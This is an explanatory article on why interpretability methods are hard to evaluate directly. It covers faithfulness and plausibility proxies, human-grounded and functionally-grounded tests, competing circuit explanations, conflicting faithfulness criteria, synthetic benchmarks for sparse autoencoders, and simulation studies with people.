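# Why interpretability is hard to evaluate directly, and the proxy measures researchers use instead

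## Explanations, concepts and what an evaluation has to show

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies why models produce the outputs they do. A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that a training procedure sets using many examples. A neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI, turns an input such as a photograph or a sentence into an output by computing layers of intermediate numbers, called activations. Engineers can read all of these numbers, but reading them does not reveal why the model produced a particular output, so researchers have devised many methods for explaining it.

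Researchers usually define an explanation broadly, as any account of why a model gives its outputs. A good explanation is true of the model and can be understood by a person. Nobody can observe either property directly, so researchers use proxy measures, which are measurable quantities that stand in for the ones they can't measure. Much of the argument about interpretability is over what a high score on such a measure proves.

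### A husky labelled "wolf"

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a deliberately flawed image classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, the classifier answered "wolf" if there was snow or a light area at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal's colour, pose or position. It therefore labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Someone who sees only that picture and the wrong label might blame the ears, the coat or the background, and wants an explanation that identifies the cause.

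Test accuracy is a poor guide to faults of this kind. Ribeiro and colleagues also trained a text classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of held-out posts. But its explanations gave weight to words from message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On web pages about religion, which have no such headers, accuracy fell to 57.3%. A version trained on cleaned posts did worse on the original test (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%), so choosing by test accuracy would have meant picking the classifier that generalized less well.

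### The forms an explanation takes

A feature attribution gives an importance score to each part of the input, such as a word or a patch of pixels. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, cuts the photograph into patches and runs the classifier on copies with random selections of patches greyed out. It then fits a simple weighted sum that predicts the classifier's output from the patches still visible. The explanation consists of the patches with the largest weights, which lie in the snow for the misclassified husky.

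Other explanations use concepts. A concept is a property a person can name, such as "striped", "snowy background" or "medical language", that a model may represent internally. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines concepts more broadly, to include units of information with no natural human description, though it notes that most research deals with the nameable kind. To test whether a model's activations represent snow, a researcher collects activations for pictures with and without snow and trains a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it to produce its answer.

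Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not need a concept chosen in advance. It is a network that learns to approximate a model's activations h as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary D, so that h ≈ Dz, where z is a list of coefficients that are nearly all zero. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total size of the coefficients. The learned features have no labels, so a person or a language model inspects the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and writes a description, such as "snow on the ground". An automated interpretability score then measures how well a language model can predict from the description when the feature is active. A language model used in this way is called a simulator. It takes the place of a human reader in predicting a feature's activity, or a model's outputs, from an explanation.

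In a concept bottleneck model, the explanation is part of the design. The model first predicts named concepts ("upright ears", "snowy background") and then predicts its answer from them, after training on examples labelled with both. The list of concepts may be too short for the task, which reduces accuracy. Barez and colleagues describe newer variants that recover accuracy by letting extra, unnamed information through the bottleneck. This causes leakage, meaning that information reaches the answer by a route the explanation does not describe, which inflates the explanation's score.

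Finally, a language model can explain its answers in writing. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes systems that answer and then explain, those that write the explanation first and base the answer on it, and those that learn to produce both together. Chain-of-thought reasoning, the step-by-step text that many language models generate before an answer, also looks like an explanation, although researchers introduced it mainly to improve answers.

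### Faithfulness, understandability and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what the model does. (Part of the literature calls it "fidelity".) Understandability is how well a person can grasp an explanation and use it. Both already appear in the formula behind LIME, which chooses the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g).

L measures how badly g imitates the classifier f on altered copies of the photograph, with π giving more weight to copies close to the original. Ω measures how complicated g is, for instance by counting its non-zero weights. A low L is a proxy for faithfulness, and a low Ω is a proxy for understandability. An explanation can do well on one and badly on the other.

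In the husky example, the classifier is a weighted sum over activations from an early layer of Inception, a Google image network. A printout of every weight and activation for the photograph would reproduce the answer "wolf" exactly, but no reader could tell from it that the classifier relied on the snow. Descriptions of internal features can fail in the same way. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey of the field, observes that a description may be accurate but incomprehensible. A text generator trained on human descriptions of animals might instead give the reason "it has the long muzzle of a wolf", which anyone can understand but which is false of this classifier. A reader who believed it would expect the answer "wolf" for a long-muzzled wolf on grass, but the classifier answers "husky".

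The sentence about the muzzle also has plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful. People do tell wolves from dogs by the head. Explaining the error by the snow is faithful and easy to understand, but it may at first seem odd to a reader because snow is a bad reason for calling an animal a wolf. A correct explanation of a faulty model ought to look wrong, so if evaluators simply ask people how sensible an explanation seems, they will mark down the one that exposes the fault.

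Plausibility and understandability are easy to confuse. Sun, like many researchers, uses "plausibility" for whether an explanation appears coherent and understandable, and "utility" for whether it helps someone reach a goal. Appearing understandable is a weaker property than being understandable, because a reader may find a coloured heat map persuasive and still be unable to predict the classifier's next answer.

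Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also show that an explanation can help users without being faithful. In their invented example, a system highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is incorrect. Users learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions improve because they can tell when the model is wrong. But the highlights are unrelated to how the model reached its answers.

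Barez and colleagues describe a "faithfulness–understandability gap" in which researchers often show that their explanations are understandable and informative, but pay less attention to whether they match the model's mechanism. This rewards persuasive explanations. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) made the same complaint about the reasons language models give for their own answers, and conjectured that training on human preferences may make those reasons less faithful. The lack of an agreed measure of faithfulness is better documented than this proposed cause, and Sun still finds that the existing criteria disagree with one another.

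Understandability depends on who is reading. In *Interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) draw a similar distinction between "descriptive accuracy", which is whether an interpretation captures what the model has learned, and "relevancy", which is whether it gives a particular audience insight into its problem. In their example, a doctor diagnosing a single patient needs different information from an engineer checking whether an image classifier discriminates by race.

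### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) introduced the most widely used scheme for organising such tests. It has three levels, which differ in how closely they resemble real use and in the resources they require.

In application-grounded evaluation, real users do a real task with the system's explanations. If an explanation is supposed to help doctors diagnose a disease, doctors make diagnoses with it, and the experimenters count errors caught or new facts found. Doshi-Velez and Kim also ask for a demanding baseline, which is how much an explanation written by a human helps other people with the same task. Success in such a study is strong evidence because the study directly tests what the system is for. However, these studies take up the time of scarce experts and need careful design to keep other influences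 out.

In human-grounded evaluation, people work on a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. Participants don't need to be experts, so the experiment is cheaper and can be larger. They may choose the better of two explanations, or say what would have to change in the input to produce a different output (for the husky, a good answer is to remove the snow). They may also receive an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Doshi-Velez and Kim call this task forward simulation. It measures simulatability, which is how well someone given explanations can predict the model's outputs.

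The husky experiment is an evaluation at this level. Ribeiro and colleagues showed ten pictures with the classifier's answers to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight answers were correct, but the classifier had labeled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The researchers asked whether the students trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart, then showed the same pictures with LIME explanations and asked again.

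| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the faulty classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large for so small a group, but part of it may come from the second look, since no comparison group looked at the pictures twice without explanations. The experiment's designers had also planted the fault, so they could mark "snow" as the right answer, an advantage that real cases lack.

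Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formal quantity instead of people, such as the depth of a decision tree (a model that reaches its answer through a chain of yes-or-no questions). Measuring it costs almost nothing and needs no ethics approval. Billa et al. (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, regard human ratings as subjective and nearly impossible to standardise, so they count non-zero coefficients in linear models and nodes in trees, and compare only models of the same family. Formal tests can address faithfulness too. Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers that could use at most ten words of any product review, so they knew which words mattered, and LIME recovered more than 90% of them. This kind of test requires models simple enough for the experimenters to know the answer.

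Doshi-Velez and Kim consider a formal proxy most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that it tracks what people find interpretable, although they allow exceptions for immature methods and for cases where human experiments would be unethical. For example, the number of nodes in a decision tree measures the effort of reading it only if people cope better with smaller trees. *XALIGN* (2026), a paper on visual tools for understanding explanations, cites a finding by Lage and colleagues that cognitive complexity predicts people's task performance better than model size alone.

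Researchers still turn to substitutes because human studies are expensive. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) calls human evaluation expensive and hard to replicate, and proposes using language models in place of human participants. This method falls between Doshi-Velez and Kim's levels, because the task may be designed for people but a model performs it. Their condition that a proxy be validated beforehand applies to the simulated participant as much as to a count of nodes.

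### An underspecified task

Researchers have never agreed on what they are trying to measure. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) called the task of interpretation "underspecified". Researchers declared their models interpretable without defining the word, and they wanted interpretability for different reasons, including trust in the model, hypotheses about causes, confidence that the model would work under new conditions, useful information for decision-makers, and fairness. Some meant transparency, or an understanding of how the model works, while others meant explanations after the fact, which may be informative without revealing the mechanism. Lipton used "simulatability" in an older and stricter sense, in which a person can step through the model's whole calculation in reasonable time. By that standard, a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact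 neural network, so belonging to a supposedly interpretable family is little evidence that a model is interpretable.

Nine years later, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, found that existing definitions still gave no guidance on how to design an interpretable model. They defined a model as interpretable to a user if translating its output into human terms always gives the same result as translating the input into human terms and letting the user work out the answer. They conceded that nobody can check this directly, because it would mean trying every possible input, and even a picture of 100 black-or-white pixels has 2^100 versions, about 10^30. They then looked for assumptions that reduce the amount of checking.

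In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) take a more practical approach and propose judging interpretability research by the decisions it makes possible. They argue that interpretability lacks clear signals of success, whereas in mainstream machine learning a new method must beat its rivals on an established benchmark. At a 2025 workshop devoted to making interpretability actionable, 21.8% of submitted papers drew criticism from at least one reviewer for falling short of that aim.

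Without a settled definition, much of the practical work addresses three questions, loosely grouped here from common practice rather than taken from an official scheme. The first is whether people can use the explanation, for example to predict what the classifier will answer for the next husky. The second is whether the concept matters to the output, for example whether the answer changes from "wolf" to "husky" when an experimenter removes the snow from the picture or its trace from the activations. The third is whether the explanation improves data efficiency, so that a learner given the concept of snow needs fewer labelled photographs to reach a given level of performance.

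## Why understanding and faithfulness resist direct measurement

Researchers would rather ask directly whether an explanation is true of the model and whether someone has understood it. Instead, they ask proxy questions about use, effect and data efficiency.

### No answer key for a model's reasoning

A direct test of faithfulness would compare an explanation with a correct account of how the model reached its answer. Nobody has such an account of a trained network, because training sets the parameters without recording what they are for, and people can't supply the account afterwards. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who understood the model well enough to judge its explanations would not need them.

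Some researchers ask people to highlight the words that justify an answer, then score a model's highlights by how closely they match. This measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, since the model may have reached the same answer from other words. Explanations built into a model may also be unfaithful. Many networks contain an attention mechanism, which computes how much weight to give each word, and some researchers treated these weights as an explanation of the model's output. Later work cast doubt on their faithfulness, and Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs testing like any other.

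Without an answer key, researchers test for consequences that they expect faithfulness to have. Jacovi and Goldberg trace these tests to three assumptions, and each can fail:

- Two models give the same answers only if they reason in the same way, so a method is unfaithful if it explains two such models differently. But Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, note that one of two identically behaving models may rely on sound computation and the other on brittle shortcuts. A faithful method ought to explain those two differently.
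- A model that gives similar answers to similar inputs has reasoned about them similarly, so a tiny change to the input should barely change the explanation. This penalises a faithful explanation of a model whose reasoning really does jump about.
- Each part of the input contributes independently, so deleting the parts with the highest importance scores should change the answer. This fails when either of two words would have been enough.

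One counterexample is enough for a test of this kind to refute a method, but confirming the method would mean checking a vast number of inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail a strict test somewhere, because an explanation simpler than the model must lose information. They therefore want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness, which still requires defining faithfulness. They also want researchers to ask for which models, tasks and inputs a method is faithful enough to be useful.

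### Understanding depends on the reader and the purpose

Understanding is a mental state, so experimenters have to infer it from what a person does, such as answering questions, predicting outputs or making decisions. Correct answers are imperfect evidence. Suppose a reader thinks the husky classifier responds to winter scenes, when it responds to snow or any light area at the bottom of the picture. This reader will predict most of its answers correctly but be wrong about a husky on a pale beach. A test using only winter photographs would not reveal the misunderstanding.

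What counts as understanding also depends on what the reader wants to do. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) examines highlights, the words a system marks in a text to explain its answer. Highlights that help one reader may be useless to another. Someone disputing a decision wants to know whether the model ignored an important passage. A developer wants to know whether the model relied on the wrong words or drew the wrong conclusion from the right ones. Someone seeking advice wants to know whether to trust the answer.

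Readers also bring their own ideas about what the highlights mean. Jacovi and Goldberg cite a 1944 experiment by Heider and Simmel in which people attributed emotions and intentions to animated shapes, and they argue that people do the same with models. They imagine two systems that both classify a long, mixed review of a plastic book holder as positive. One highlights only the word "nice", while the other highlights enough of the review to serve as a summary. Readers of the summary will probably assume that the system condensed the review first and then judged it. Because of this assumption, they seem able to tell from the summary, but not from the single word, whether the product's sturdiness affected the decision. The assumption may be false.

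An understandability score therefore describes a particular combination of explanation, readers and task. Sun likewise concludes that no single metric is sufficient for all tasks and applications.

### Several explanations for one behaviour

Even complete evidence about a model may fit several incompatible explanations equally well. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes this problem, which philosophers call underdetermination.

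Lee and colleagues give the example of a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish and has to choose a grammatical gender. In its training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. Researchers find a neuron (a single unit of the network) that makes the model choose the masculine "el". They could say it detects doctors, which would mean the model infers gender from profession, or that it detects men, which would not be a bias. Both descriptions fit the training data perfectly. In this case, researchers could distinguish between them with more evidence, such as sentences about female doctors or male nurses.

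In other cases the competing explanations agree on every possible input. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons, so they could test every circuit, meaning every subset of neurons and connections that might carry out the behaviour. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit's neurons could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways on average. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons whose states matched each algorithm's steps, including when the researchers altered those states. Both algorithms matched perfectly, in 159 ways in total.

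As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one explanation.

These networks are toys, but similar findings have followed in language models. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". They found two sub-networks that each used about 4% of the model's connections and favoured the correct name every time. The two shared only 96 of the 2,351 connections they used between them. When the researchers removed either one and kept the rest of the model, accuracy fell to about 46%, so each sub-network looked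 both sufficient and necessary. They had searched for such pairs by penalising overlap, so the result shows that alternatives exist but not that an ordinary search would find them.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested three models with one to two billion parameters on questions that require an intermediate step. For example, to answer "Scar" to one question about *The Lion King*, the model must first identify the main character, Simba. Yavuz selected 12 neurons for each question. In the *Lion King* example, overwriting their activations with those from a simpler question about the main character changed the answer to "Simba". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. For some questions, two subsets with no neuron in common could each make the model prefer the other answer. This was true of 3 of the 10 questions where the full group had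 that effect in one model, 7 of 10 in another and 7 of 8 in the third.

Chen and colleagues attribute such results to language models themselves, in which several mechanisms support the same task during normal operation. The results also depend on the choice of method. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and obtained circuits that were not functionally interchangeable. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that a circuit may match the full model on one input while computing a vastly different function, so agreement on a single example is very weak evidence.

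Méloux and colleagues note that someone who only wants to predict or control a model may not care whether an explanation is unique. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities but make the same predictions. Similarly, a developer who wants to stop the husky classifier from relying on snow can use any explanation that lets them do it. But a lender who wants to show that a model ignored an applicant's sex can't rely on a single valid explanation that leaves sex out, because another valid explanation might include it.

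### Faithfulness as an incomplete requirement

In their paper on highlights, Jacovi and Goldberg call the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete". In their main example, a selector picks words from a text and a predictor receives only those words and gives the answer. Researchers had accepted these highlighted words as faithful because the predictor provably received nothing else.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe two ways in which such highlights can mislead. In the first, which they call a Trojan explanation, the selector computes the answer itself and encodes it in its choice of highlights, for example by highlighting the start of the text for one answer and the end for another. To test whether this was possible in practice, they trained a separate classifier to predict a system's answers from only the positions of the highlighted words. The classifier was right up to 69% of the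 time on movie reviews, against 50% for guessing, but barely beat chance on another dataset. The positions therefore carried some information about the answer, but the experiment could not show that the system's own predictor used it.

In the other case, the highlighted word is a real but misleading reason. A review reads "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The selector classifies the review as negative because of "Iran", but its training rewards highlighting words that people would choose, so it passes on "disappointed". The predictor receives that word and outputs "negative". The highlight meets the accepted definition of faithfulness, yet changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would change the answer. Both are cases of leakage, because a reader cannot tell from the highlight that the selector has already determined the answer.

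They propose first deciding what readers will take a highlight to mean, then building a system that makes that meaning true. In their design, the predictor answers from the full text, the selector picks words afterwards, and the system checks that the predictor gives the same answer from those words alone. This guarantees that the highlighted words support the answer. The system could still highlight "disappointed" in the review above, so readers can't assume the highlight is a complete list of causes.

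### Criteria that rank explanations in opposite orders

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, develop this idea for feature attributions and highlights. Let s(x) be the model's score for its own answer on input x, such as the probability of "wolf". An explanation picks out a set R of features as important. Two common criteria, which DeYoung and colleagues introduced in 2020, are

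sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed).

Lower sufficiency is better because the selected features alone nearly preserve the score. Higher comprehensiveness is better because the score falls when they are removed.

Suppose a model has three inputs, a, b and c, and its score is 0.6·max(a, b) + 0.3·c. When all three inputs are 1, the score is 0.9. Removing an input means setting that input to 0. One explanation selects a and another selects c.

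| Explanation | Score with only this input | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without this input | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | 0.6 | **0.3** | 0.9 | 0 |
| {c} | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | **0.3** |

Sufficiency ranks {a} first and comprehensiveness ranks {c} first because a and b are redundant. Keeping only a preserves two-thirds of the score, but removing it does not lower the score because b remains. Both rankings are correct, since sufficiency measures how much of the score an input preserves on its own and comprehensiveness measures how much the score falls without it.

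Shanklin and colleagues call two criteria rank-non-equivalent if there is at least one model, input and pair of explanations that they rank in opposite orders. They prove that this holds for every pairing of sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity. Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, applies to an attribution φ that gives every feature a number:

infidelity = average over I of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])².

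Here I is a change to the input, φ·I is the drop in score the attribution predicts for that change, and the term in square brackets is the actual drop. A lower value is better. The proof uses a model with four yes-or-no inputs and three attributions, and each criterion ranks a different attribution first. It shows that reversals are possible, but not how often they occur in practice.

To explain the reversals, Shanklin and colleagues break any such test of faithfulness into three parts:

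- **Comparisons:** which altered inputs the evaluator compares with the original.
- **Assessment:** which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour.
- **Aggregation:** how the evaluator combines the results into one number, usually by averaging.

Changing only the comparisons an evaluator makes can reverse the ranking of two attributions. In the three-input model, suppose one attribution assigns a, b and c the values (0, 0, 0.3) and another assigns them (0.3, 0.3, 0.3). If the evaluator removes one input at a time, the first has an infidelity of 0 and the second 0.06. With two removed at a time, the first has an infidelity of 0.12 and the second 0.06, because only the second predicts the large drop when a and b are both removed. Yavuz found that the choice of comparison also matters inside a real language model answering questions about capital cities. Setting 12 neurons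 to zero cut the model's margin in favour of the right answer by 27%, but replacing their activations with those from other capital questions had almost no effect.

Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published criteria in this form. They consider whether researchers disagree because they have rival ideas of faithfulness, fill in one incomplete idea differently, or measure the same quantity with different errors. They argue for the second explanation, since all eight criteria check a claim about the model against its scores and differ over what the claim is. The criteria agree on this partly because the framework admits only tests that compare a fixed model's outputs on different inputs. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must match the model's internal computation has a rival idea of faithfulness, and no choice of the three parts would satisfy them.

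The choice has practical consequences in lending. US law requires a lender that refuses credit to tell the applicant the principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed selecting these reasons with Shapley values. This method divides the difference between the applicant's risk score and an approved applicant's score among the factors, averaging each factor's effect over every order in which the factors could change. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant with a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit, which add 4 points of risk together but none separately. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The method assigns 2 points each to credit history and credit use, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use alone would remove all 4 points. If the lender's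 record of credit use were wrong, the applicant would not know from the notice to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone can also miss factors that act together. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking attributes none of the penalty to either factor. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of the notice supports comparing the applicant with someone who only just qualified, but does not settle how to treat factors that act together.

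By 2021, researchers were complaining that there were too many evaluation procedures, and they suspected that papers introduced new ones without stating which question they answered. Some of the disagreement between procedures arises because an importance score might describe one trained model, the models that a training procedure tends to produce, or the task itself. A test that deletes features and then retrains the model provides evidence about training, so Shanklin and colleagues exclude it from their framework. But their eight criteria all concern one fixed model and one input, and some still reverse each other's rankings. The 2021 diagnosis is therefore right only if "stating the question" includes stating what the explanation is supposed to mean, which comparisons are relevant to it and how to combine them.

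### Models with planted features

Experimenters can know the correct answer in advance by building it into the system. Ribeiro and colleagues' ten-word review classifiers were a simple case, and researchers have made synthetic benchmarks for concept bottleneck models in the same way. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to do this for the features that sparse autoencoders are supposed to find.

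Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark uses artificial activations instead of a language model's. Each activation is a sum of features from a known list, and each feature has its own direction and strength. There are 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, so their directions have to overlap, a condition called superposition. About 34 are active at a time. Some tend to occur together, and 10,880 belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature can be active only when a general one is, as "golden retriever" requires "dog". Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE on 200 million of these activations each. They gave each SAE 4,096 features, fewer than the true number, because they believe that SAEs for language models also have fewer features than the models they are trained on.

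They then matched each learned feature to the closest planted feature and checked whether the two were active at the same times. They measured this with F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true occurrences that the SAE detects, and equals 1 when both are perfect. The best type of SAE reached about 0.88. Probes trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the information needed to detect those features was present.

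The planted features also show that an SAE can reconstruct activations accurately, which is how researchers often judge SAEs, without finding the true features. The Matching Pursuit SAE had the best reconstruction in the benchmark but matched the planted features poorly. As the overlap between features increased, its reconstruction improved while its match with the planted features got worse. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar gap with 3,200 planted features in 100 dimensions. Three of the four SAE types tested accounted for 67–73% of the variation in the activations but recovered almost none of the features.

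The implications of these results for ordinary models are less clear. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present their benchmark as a lower bound. SAEs rely on the assumption that concepts correspond to directions in the activations, and the benchmark is built so that this is true, so a method that fails there is unlikely to work on a real model. They also reproduce several patterns already known from language models, including the advantage of probes over SAEs and the mismatch between good reconstruction and good features. This makes the benchmark more credible, though predicting a new result on language models before anyone measured it would be a stronger test.

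Success on the benchmark would prove much less than failure would, because nobody knows how many features a language model has, how strongly they overlap or whether all of them are directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that real networks may contain phenomena they did not think to include in the benchmark. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, examines another synthetic experiment, in which recovery changed with the method's settings, including the range of feature frequencies it was set to target. The survey treats this as a finding about the synthetic model, with no bearing on how well SAEs recover rare features of language.

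The problem of multiple explanations remains even when researchers plant the answer. Some benchmarks for circuits start from a network with a known mechanism and score a method by how closely the circuit it finds matches that mechanism. Chen and colleagues object that this assumes only one explanation is correct. A method that found a different circuit performing the same task equally well would receive a lower score.

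## Testing understandability with people

The simplest proxy for understandability is the size of an explanation, such as its number of non-zero coefficients, tree nodes or terms in a rule. A computer can count these instantly, so researchers can use size to compare many models. Billa et al. tested 16 kinds of interpretable model on 216 datasets, which took more than 700,000 training runs, and no team could recruit people to read that many models. But experiments only partly support the assumption that people find smaller explanations easier to use.

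### Explanation size

Doshi-Velez and Kim called the basic units of an explanation "cognitive chunks" and suspected that their number and form affect readers. A chunk can be a raw input, such as a single symptom, or a new unit built from several inputs, such as "neurological disorder" for a group of diseases. Defining a new unit shortens the rules that use it, but the reader has to learn the definition first.

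In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested which kinds of complexity slow people down. They wrote sets of rules by hand and presented them as the reasoning of a machine-learning system that recommended meals or medicines to aliens, so participants could not rely on what they already knew. One rule might link rainy weather and a grumpy mood to dairy or vegetables. Participants had to pick a recommendation that fitted the rules, check one that the researchers suggested, or work out whether changing one fact about the alien would make a difference. The researchers recruited 900 people online and analysed the answers of the 367 who met their criteria, chiefly passing a set of practice questions.

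| Addition to the explanation | Extra time per question |
|---|---|
| One more concept built from several conditions | about 6 seconds |
| One more term in each rule's conclusion | about 2 seconds |
| One more line | about 1 second |
| One more repetition of a condition | 1–2 seconds, not distinguishable from zero |

New concepts clearly slowed readers for both meals and medicines, while extra length had a statistically significant effect in only one of the two. Readers spent about as long on one new concept as on six extra lines, so counting lines alone misjudges the effort. Participants were also 8 to 13 seconds faster when a compound condition was written out inside the rules than when it was named and defined separately. Shortening rules by naming their parts therefore slowed readers down. Lage and colleagues suggest that the names may have made the rules harder to scan.

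None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. The instructions put accuracy before speed, so any difficulty probably showed up as longer response times. Participants also tended to rate rules as harder to use when they took longer to answer, but online workers who finish faster earn more per hour, which may have influenced their ratings. Because the rules did not come from a model, the experiment tested only how well people read an explanation, not whether the explanation was faithful to a model.

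There are also several ways to count size, and they can disagree. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, collected a large set of sufficiently accurate models for each of four datasets and scored them on four counts:

- the number of nodes in the tree
- the number of features the tree uses anywhere
- the average number of steps to an answer
- the average number of different features along the way

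For neural networks, they took these counts from small trees that imitated the network around particular inputs. They then treated one count as the true measure of interpretability, picked the best model by that count, and checked how it ranked on each of the others. It sometimes ranked far down the list, so optimising the wrong proxy can miss the most interpretable model. In the same simulations, computing the right measure on a small sample of inputs could find a better model than computing the wrong measure on a thousand. This supports using small human studies over large automatic counts, provided that the human studies measure what matters.

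The same researchers went on to search for interpretable models using people's responses directly. They looked for the model M that maximises

p(X | M) · p(M),

where p(X | M) is high if M fits the data X well, and p(M) is high if people find M easy to use. They estimated p(M) by timing how long people took to work out the model's answer on each input, subtracting the average time from a fixed maximum. After each round, a statistical model estimated which untried model people would read fastest, and the researchers tested that one next. Over ten rounds the response times fell. For a dataset about edible and poisonous mushrooms, the search ended at a tree with the fewest nodes and shortest paths. For census data about income, it ended at a tree with the fewest features. The participants were a small group of machine-learning researchers, so this is a trend rather than a firm result, but no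 single count would have led to both trees. Lage and colleagues also cite a case from medicine in which doctors preferred longer decision trees to shorter ones.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) examined explanation size in a setting much closer to real work. Its 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews of cases such as credit applications and financial transactions. They saw a model's risk score, usually with a bar chart of Shapley values, which divide the score among the features of the case. They then decided whether the case was risky and rated their confidence and the explanation's clarity. The charts came from eight versions of Shapley values, which differ in what replaces a feature when the method treats it as absent (such as zero, the average, or values from other cases). Everything else on the screen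 stayed the same.

The researchers measured sparsity, or how far an explanation concentrates on a few features, with the ratio

(|φ₁| + … + |φ_d|) / √(φ₁² + … + φ_d²),

where φ₁ to φ_d are the importance scores of the d features. The ratio is 1 if a single feature has all the importance and 2 if four features share it equally, so a lower value means a sparser explanation. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues report that sparsity went with lower confidence, although researchers usually assume that short explanations are easier to take in. Comparing the eight versions gives this reading some support. The least sparse version raised the odds of a higher confidence rating the most, by 58% relative to no explanation, but the next least sparse hardly changed them. The sparsest version was one of three that participants rated as confusing.

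However, confidence is a doubtful standard for judging sparsity. None of the eight versions reliably made participants' decisions more accurate than having no explanation, yet several made participants more confident. If extra confidence does not come with better decisions, an explanation that leaves people less confident may be better for them. Clarity ratings did not match the automatic measures either. The version that fills in zeros did best on a common faithfulness test, which removes features in order of importance and tracks how quickly the model's predictions become uncertain, but participants rated it the least clear.

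### How a simulation test works

A count of nodes describes the explanation, whereas a simulation test measures what a reader has learned from it. Researchers treat someone who can predict the model's outputs as having understood the model, at least for inputs like those in the test. A careful test has four steps:

1. Participants study examples of inputs together with the model's outputs and an explanation of each output.
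2. The researchers take the explanations away.
3. Participants predict the model's outputs for inputs they have not seen before.
4. The researchers compare their accuracy with a baseline, which is the accuracy of people who studied the same examples without explanations.

The baseline is necessary because people can often predict a model's outputs without any explanation. A good animal classifier usually gives the right answer, so a participant who ignores the explanations and names the animal in each picture will predict most of its outputs. Researchers can prevent this by choosing test cases so that the model is wrong on half of them. A participant who gives the true answer every time then scores 50%.

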